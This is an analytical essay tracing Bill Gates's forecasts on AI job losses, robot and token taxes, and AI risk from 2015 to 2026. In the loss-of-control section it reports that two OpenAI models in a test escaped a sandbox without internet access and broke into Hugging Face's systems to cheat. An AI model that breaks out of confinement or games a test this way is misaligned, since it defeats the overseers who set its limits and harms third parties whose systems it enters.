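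The forecast is also conditional. In the full text, which an Italian site published as *L'era turbolenta dell'AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali* (Gates, 2026), he expects new jobs to be far fewer than today's unless governments adopt the right policies. If governments act and employment holds up, he can say the policies worked.

### Why Gates expects this time to be different

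Gates contrasts AI with the mechanization of farming, when Americans moved over several generations into office jobs that needed human thinking. He argues that AI can do that thinking too, so the jobs that would once have absorbed displaced workers can also be automated. He told The New York Times that AI would spread through the whole economy and leave little room for one industry to take in workers from another.

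Gates expects AI to disrupt work faster than the personal computer did. By his account, the PC took twenty years to change office work much because developers had to write the software, prices had to fall and people had to learn to use the machines. AI runs on devices people already own, responds to ordinary language and can learn a job from the training video made for human recruits. Gates concludes that the disruption will take about a decade, too little time for most people to retrain for the new jobs, which mostly require skills that take years to learn.

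Competition forces companies to automate, because a company that does can cut its prices and its rivals have to follow. If the established firms all hold back, a start-up will automate. Gates expects the biggest change once AI makes almost no errors, because companies will then have no reason to pay a person to check its work.

Economists have a standard objection, which James Bessen made in Fortune (2017) when Gates first proposed taxing robots. Whether automation destroys jobs in an industry depends on demand, Bessen argued, and it was creating more jobs than it destroyed. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose a technology halves the labour needed for each unit of a product, and the price halves too. If ε is the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly sales respond to price, then sales rise by a factor of 2^ε and employment changes by

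2^ε × ½ = 2^(ε − 1)

Employment rises by about 41% if ε is 1.5 and falls by about 29% if ε is 0.5. The price cuts in Gates's third step can therefore create work, which he accepts for software.

But the formula applies only if people still do half the work. If AI does all of it, each unit needs no labour, so no amount of demand brings the jobs back. The disagreement is over whether people will still do enough tasks better or more cheaply than machines, including tasks nobody has thought of yet. History can't settle that, because no earlier machine could learn new tasks across the whole economy.

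Gates agrees that past breakthroughs created more jobs than they eliminated, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports him saying that the AI era is "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different", which he called "a hell of a claim". The adverbs don't strengthen the argument about cognition, which is good if AI keeps improving in all areas but much weaker if AI stays unreliable at a few things that every job needs.

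### The evidence so far

The most detailed data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these data to follow a fixed set of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compares employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

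Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6%, and employment grew by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

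Two details fit Gates's account well. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra departures. The losses are also concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising in jobs where they mostly use it to help them work.

The evidence that AI caused the gap is suggestive at best. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call the findings descriptive. Still, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against the popular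 rival explanation that higher rates caused it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that studies using other data and methods have produced a range of results. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar harm to the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. A job market that is bad for young people generally could explain part of this, but that explanation works less well for the ADP firms, where young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew.

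Some of Gates's critics claim more than the data support. Anil Gupta, a business professor, replied that hiring and entry-level data show no disruption (University of Maryland's Smith School, *Smith's Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates' AI Job‑Loss Warnings*, 2026). That is fair for the economy as a whole, but hard to reconcile with a 19% gap among the youngest workers.

This evidence can test only one forecast in the table, the one from January 2026 that AI's effect will grow. That forecast is on course, although part of the widening came before Gates wrote the letter. The early losses don't count as a successful prediction, because his August essay cites an earlier version of the Stanford study as evidence of them. A better test is whether the losses spread to mid-level workers, as he expects. They haven't yet, and employment of people aged 35 to 40 at the ADP firms was up by about 11%.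 Young people also still have other places to work, since jobs less exposed to AI have grown. The robot forecast can't be judged before about 2030, or the one about free expertise before 2035. Permanent job losses will take even longer to confirm, since they would have to outlast at least one recovery.

### Reserved jobs, and taxes on robots and tokens

Gates's best-known remedy is "Human Reserved" work, which machines could do but society keeps for people. He compares it to a nature reserve, where people could build but choose not to. Some jobs would stay human permanently, and he suggested childcare and jury service to Axios. Others would get temporary protection because their workers can't easily change careers. His example is a 55-year-old construction worker, who can't just be told to move into elder care and enjoy it. In teaching and mental health care, a person would stay in charge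 and use AI to do more.

Gates told Axios that 40% of jobs could initially be reserved for humans "in a very extreme form" of the policy, and he couldn't get the figure any higher. GeekWire reports that he had worked on the problem with Claude, trying shorter working days and earlier retirement to spread the remaining work around. The 40% is the most he thinks the policy could reserve, not a forecast that the other 60% of jobs will vanish. He doesn't yet know who would choose the jobs, how to stop companies from cheating, or what would happen to trade if another country let robots do the same work.

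He also wants to tax robots and AI tokens. He first proposed the robot tax in February 2017, when he told the news site Quartz that a robot doing a factory worker's $50,000 job should be taxed at a similar level. Bessen agreed that displaced workers needed money for retraining but thought the tax would slow job creation. The 2026 proposal uses the same logic. An employer pays payroll tax on a worker but can usually write off the cost of a robot immediately, so the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

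The write-off is a weaker point than it sounds because employers also deduct wages from their taxable profits. The tax code favors robots mainly through the payroll tax, which applies to wages. The employer's share in the United States is 7.65% of most wages, or $3,825 on a $50,000 salary. Removing it would matter when a worker and a robot cost about the same, but it wouldn't save the worker in Gates's own example, who earns $20 an hour and loses the job to a robot that costs $10. Gates claims only that a robot tax would slow the change "a little" and raise money as income tax receipts fall. He replies to economists who call it inefficient that they overlook the value of work to people and that a richer society can afford some waste. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that much of AI runs on, also opposes the robot tax, according to Fortune (2026).

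The most detailed criticism came from Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni accepts Gates's account of the problem and supports the robot tax, but he thinks a tax on tokens would measure the wrong thing. A class learning calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens all day, while a model that replaces a 40-person call centre might use relatively few. Companies could also avoid the tax by running models on their own machines or switching to Chinese ones.

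Etzioni adds that the price of a given level of AI performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024, so the tax base would keep shrinking. How much this matters depends on the tax's design, which Gates hasn't specified. A 10% tax on the price would have fallen from $2 per million tokens to less than a cent. A flat tax of $2 per million tokens would have kept raising the same amount per token, but by October 2024 it would have been nearly thirty times the price of the tokens themselves, which would be ruinous for the cheap medical and teaching tools that Gates wants to exempt.

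Etzioni would reserve jobs for people where human presence matters in itself, such as telling a patient about an incurable disease. He opposes protecting jobs just because the workers have nowhere else to go, which he says makes services more expensive and only delays the loss. He also doubts that there are enough people to fill the reserved jobs. American home care aides earn a median of $34,900 a year, and government statisticians project about 765,000 openings annually through 2034. He argues that if only humans could provide care in that market, it would go to the families who can outbid everyone else. Etzioni has an interest in keeping care open to machines, because he sits on the board of a company that makes an AI companion for old people, but the shortage is real. He would rather spend the proceeds of a robot tax on retraining and on topping up the pay of workers who end up in lower-paid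 jobs.

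## Risk and benefit: from the 2015 warning on superintelligence to the 2026 essay

Gates has described job losses in more detail than any other danger of AI, but his first clear public warning, in January 2015, was about *superintelligence*, AI that exceeds the best human abilities across nearly all intellectual work. Almost twenty years earlier, he had agreed with David Letterman that a thinking computer was a scary thought.

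### The Reddit answer of 2015

On 28 January 2015 a Reddit user asked Gates how much of an existential threat superintelligent machines would be. Gates replied that he was "in the camp that is concerned", according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. He wrote that machines would first do a lot of jobs without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well", but that "a few decades after that" their intelligence would be strong enough to worry about. He agreed with Elon Musk, who had just pledged $10 million for research on the risks of AI, and didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

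Gates gave the order of events but didn't say when machines would start doing a lot of jobs, so the "few decades" have no starting point. Counting 20 to 30 years from 2015 puts the start of the worry between 2035 and 2045, and counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 puts it between 2042 and 2052. He also gave no probability and didn't say what he was afraid the machines would do.

Gates was still keen on AI despite his worries. In the same session he promoted a Microsoft project called Personal Agent, which would remember everything for its user, much like the agents in *The Road Ahead*. According to The Week, he also said he would probably have become an AI researcher if Microsoft had failed.

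A few days earlier Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft Research, had taken the opposite view. Asked about the long-term prospect of losing control of some kinds of intelligence, he answered, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen". The Week overstated this as a belief that AI posed no great risks. Horvitz had argued only that researchers would be "very proactive" about how they put AI systems to use, and so would keep control of them.

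Other researchers thought the subject was premature. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) published replies from Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and the two founders of the start-up Vicarious. Musk had invested in Vicarious partly to keep an eye on the field, but the company was doing nothing to guard against superintelligence. One reply was that superintelligence would not appear suddenly or by accident. Another was that researchers would be baffled if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse. LeCun distinguished intelligence from autonomy, arguing that a system can be very capable without having aims of its own.

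These replies contradict Gates less than the magazine's headline suggests. He had put the danger decades away, and the researchers were mostly saying that it wasn't close. LeCun's point is a real objection, because Gates hadn't explained why a more intelligent machine would be harder to control. But the researchers' sense of timing now looks worse than his. Bengio, for one, changed his mind and in 2023 signed a call to pause the training of the largest models and a statement on the risk of extinction.

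### The remarks of 2016 and 2019

In another Reddit session, in 2016, a user asked Gates whether he agreed with Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking that AI was an existential threat and needed regulation. According to Hutt, in *Bill Gates on Reddit*, he replied that he hadn't seen "any concrete proposal on how you would do the regulation". He thought the idea worth discussing because a few people controlling "a platform with extreme intelligence" would create dangers of power and, eventually, control. He said Hawking shared this view, though Hawking's best-known warning was that AI would redesign itself and leave humans behind. In the danger Gates described, the machines work as intended but their owners become too powerful.

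At the launch of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in March 2019, Gates said that the world "hasn't had that many technologies that are both promising and dangerous", and compared AI to nuclear energy and nuclear weapons. He raised this when two former students asked about ethics, but he spent most of his time on health, according to Stanford HAI's *Bill Gates joins graduates of Stanford AI4ALL in a fireside chat* (2019). He said machine learning had helped researchers understand how a two-cent dose of an antibiotic, given once a year, could save a hundred thousand children, and he expected the highest return on AI to come in Africa.

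### 2023: "manageable", but not for superintelligence

Gates again gave most of the space to AI's benefits in "The Age of AI has Begun", his March 2023 essay. PC Gamer highlighted his argument that AI would matter most in poor countries, where most deaths of children under five occur and many people never see a doctor. He also wrote that superintelligent AIs were coming and would probably be able to set their own goals, which might conflict with humanity's. But he thought the breakthroughs of the preceding months had not brought such systems substantially closer, and that the danger of AI running out of control was "no more urgent today" than it had been before those breakthroughs.

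That judgement looks poor now. Gates wrote it six months after he watched, astonished, as an early GPT-4 passed the biology exam he had set. He treated the advance as proof of what AI could do for health and education, but as having almost no bearing on how soon AI might become dangerous.

That same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter in which it asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Gates opposed the idea, telling ABC News that if you pause only "the good guys", "you're probably hurting yourself", a remark that Good Morning America recalled in 2026. Yet he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it was compatible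 with opposing the pause, because the statement contained no policy proposals.

Six weeks later he published an essay on the risks. Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, reported it as a dismissal of fears that AI could destroy humanity, which is hard to reconcile with his signature. Gates wrote that the future of AI was neither as grim nor as rosy as some people thought, and called the risks manageable. But he limited the essay to risks that already existed or soon would. He set aside AI that could learn any task and the question of whether anyone should build it, so his reassurance did not cover superintelligence.

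Gates argued from history that the nearer risks could be managed. Society had handled cars with speed limits and licences instead of banning them, and non-proliferation treaties had helped to prevent the nuclear war his generation feared. He also expected AI to solve some of the problems it caused. Software could detect deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio), and he was "guardedly optimistic" that security teams with the latest AI could keep up with hackers. The need to keep up was also his main argument against a six-month pause in AI development, since criminals and would-be bioterrorists would not stop work.

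### January and February 2025

In February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Gates would like to ask a time traveller whether AI had doomed humanity or helped it. By January 2025 he had dropped the argument from history, telling *Wired* that anyone who compared AI to electricity or tractors didn't "get it" and that the success of earlier revolutions was "no guide for this one". investingLive's *Bill Gates says prior macro-economic analogies don't apply to AI* (2025) also quotes him as "absolutely" believing that artificial general intelligence would come in "the next few years", whereas less than two years earlier he had said a decade or a century. He added that no mechanism existed for slowing AI down.

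On 11 February 2025 Gates discussed his memoir in a public conversation with Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, at the Computer History Museum in California. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, he recalled OpenAI's leaders showing him GPT-4 and said he had told them it was "the most mind-blowing demo" since his night with the programmer Charles Simonyi at Xerox's research centre. In March 2023 he had also named these two demonstrations as the revolutionary ones of his lifetime. He dated the GPT-4 demonstration slightly too early, placing it almost three years back when it took place in September 2022.

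Gates also gave Collison's audience a list of "very scary" things. Entrepreneur's *Bill Gates Says Younger Generations Should Be Worried* quotes him as saying that nuclear war was the only one he had worried about much when he was young, and that he would now add climate change, bioterrorism or a pandemic, and "keeping control of AI in some form". This recollection is plausible. Gates told Ezra Klein in 2026 that when he left Harvard in 1975, he worried about missing a breakthrough in AI while he was busy selling simple software, but he gave no hint that he had feared what a breakthrough might do.

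Gates told Harvard that intelligence would be free. Eight days later, at the Computer History Museum, he said that keeping control of AI would require fair arbiters with a long-term view and no profit motive, but also that AI had made his foundation's ambitions far more exciting, according to the museum's *Bill Gates at CHM* (2025).

### The turn of 2026

In his annual letter of January 2026, Gates wrote that AI would change society more than anything else humans had created. He was optimistic overall but singled out two risks, job disruption and misuse by "bad actors". He did not include control of AI, which he had described as scary eleven months earlier. On misuse, he warned that a non-government group could design a biological weapon with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and alter, and called this "an even greater risk than a naturally caused pandemic". Pringle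 (2026), in *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*, set this beside his 2015 talk warning that the world was not ready for a pandemic.

The essay Gates published on 26 August was much darker. He wrote that AI would be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice", and that nobody had a plan for the transition. The first of his three risks was permanent job losses. The second was that AI would help people do harm, from fraud to cyberattacks and engineered diseases, while giving governments autonomous weapons and cheaper ways to monitor public opinion. He had reversed his 2023 view on cyberattacks. He wrote that the best security experts he knew were scared because attackers were gaining new abilities "faster than the defenders can fix all the weaknesses".

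The third risk was to children. Gates had few friends as a boy and worked hard, with his mother's help, to learn how to get on with people. He doubted he would have made the effort if he'd had an AI companion that was always available and never cross. He also worried about learning, and cited a preliminary study that linked heavier use of AI to weaker critical thinking, especially among the young, though a correlation like this can't establish which causes the other.

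His first remedy was new institutions. In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, Gates (2026) pointed out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States carried out its largest government reorganisation since the Second World War to improve one function, national security. AI would affect employment, schools, tax, elections and public health as well. He wanted national bodies that could set priorities across departments, and an international organisation that would borrow from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and ozone-layer agreements. He conceded that this would take years and need some cooperation between the United States and China.

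Gates was blunter in interviews. He told Axios (*Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, 2026) that "on the current course and speed" there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome". This is about as close as he comes to stating a probability, but he gave no deadline or measure of harm, and the forecast applies only if governments don't change course. He told GeekWire that people in the industry had named five points at which they would stop and think: easier bioweapons, easier cyberattacks, emotional dependence on machines, mass job losses and loss of control. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said. The American government's voluntary testing of new models seemed "so empty" to him because it set no limits and no consequences for exceeding them.

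### The biological and cyber thresholds

On 29 September 2026 Gates told Klein that AI had already crossed two of the five thresholds. "We crossed the cyber threshold and we crossed the bio threshold early this year," he said, as reported in *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike most of his warnings, this claim is about the present, so people can check it now.

The cyber claim is the better supported of the two. Gates pointed to models that find faults in code people had been checking for more than twenty years. He also cited the releases leading up to Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability. The same ability helps companies repair their software, as he had acknowledged in the August essay, so the outcome depends largely on whether defenders or attackers use it first.

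The evidence on biology is thinner. Gates said that designing a new pathogen used to take the resources of a state and that small groups with the latest AI could now do it. Anthropic and OpenAI had both tightened their biological safeguards in 2025, but as a precaution, because they couldn't rule out that a model would help a novice make a weapon. A group would also need the laboratory skill to produce the pathogen and spread it. Gates may be right about the design step, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. He also acknowledged that safeguards have drawbacks, and complained that Anthropic's filters were moving people with questions about cancer to weaker models.

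The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates’s Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026) describes Gates as "genuinely afraid". Klein asked him about the view, which Klein attributed to President Trump and others, that product liability and the companies' own interests would keep AI safe. Gates called relying on self-regulation "insane". In 2023 he had cited the safety rules for cars as a reason for calm, but now he complained that AI had no equivalent to the rules for cars, drugs and aircraft.

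According to ifeng, a Chinese news site, Gates told a *Financial Times* conference in November that an AI-assisted biological attack could do far more damage than Covid, and he asked for monitoring of air, sewage and blood to catch outbreaks early. In December, Bragg (2026) reported in *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality* that he expected years of such attacks. That forecast could be checked if he said which attacks count as major.

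### Loss of control, ahead of schedule

Of these interviews, Gates admitted a forecasting error most plainly on the GeekWire podcast in August 2026. The error concerned loss of control, which occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Gates said he had thought that lack of control "would be many years from now", but that people were already seeing it.

Gates offered little evidence of his own. His essay has one sentence on AI systems that "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend". He also cited a podcast to GeekWire in which Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, said that advanced models could end up working against their makers. The best public evidence was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July. During a test, two of its models hacked their way out of an environment that was supposed to have no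 internet access, then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat. Pringle quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

People did lose control of two AI systems, in the sense that a barrier built to hold them failed. This is much less than the 2015 warning implied, because the models were not superintelligent and were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, though by means it hadn't allowed. But an AI that breaks into another company to pass an exam is a concern by any ordinary standard, and it arrived eleven years after the Reddit answer. Gates had expected such concern a few decades after machines took over a lot of jobs, but job losses were still modest, so he had the order wrong too. If the 2015 answer means that control would not become a serious concern before 2035, and we assign "a few decades" 80% confidence, the forecast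 scores 0.64.

In November Gates moved the timetable up again. He expected models getting out of control to become a serious worry soon, possibly with the next releases from OpenAI and Anthropic, and he expected two major rounds of these releases in 2027. If loss of control has not become a serious worry by the end of that year, his warning will look premature.

### A change of mind or a change of emphasis?

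Gates's statements give some support to the idea that his views have stayed much the same. He called superintelligence a concern in 2015, compared AI to nuclear weapons in 2019, signed the extinction statement in 2023 and put control of AI on his list of scary things in 2025. His position on slowing AI has also changed less than it seems. In 2023 he objected to a pause that would bind only the responsible companies. In the August essay he wrote that he "would likely support" a credible plan to slow AI globally, but didn't expect one. Both statements are consistent with accepting a pause that bound everybody. He also still sees benefits in AI, and expects it to do more good than harm in the poorest countries.

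Other differences go beyond emphasis. Between 2023 and 2026, Gates reversed his views on whether defenders could keep up with hackers, whether past technologies are a useful guide, and whether loss of control was urgent. He also came to think that innovation, which he had wanted to speed up all his life, might do more harm than good. He has believed since at least 2015 that very capable AI would be dangerous, but he changed his mind about when it would become dangerous and how well society would cope.

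New AI capabilities are the most likely cause of the change, and the one Gates gives. In a New York Times interview reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said he spoke out because AI had improved far beyond his expectations and because companies had ignored the milestones they once said would call for more caution. The dates mostly fit, since Mythos and the OpenAI incident both fell between the January letter and the August essay. But the *Wired* interview shows that the change had begun earlier. Gates also told GeekWire that writing the essay had alarmed him, and that the more he wrote, the more he felt that "we really need to get our act together".

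His new view is only partly against his own interests. A warning that AI may be a net negative does not help the price of his Microsoft shares, but the mandatory monitoring of open-source models that he wants would burden some of Microsoft's cheapest competitors. He has at least put effort behind the new view. Olson (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that Gates was preparing a large campaign on AI safety, and Gates urged American lawmakers in *My open letter to Congress about AI* to make AI their top priority.
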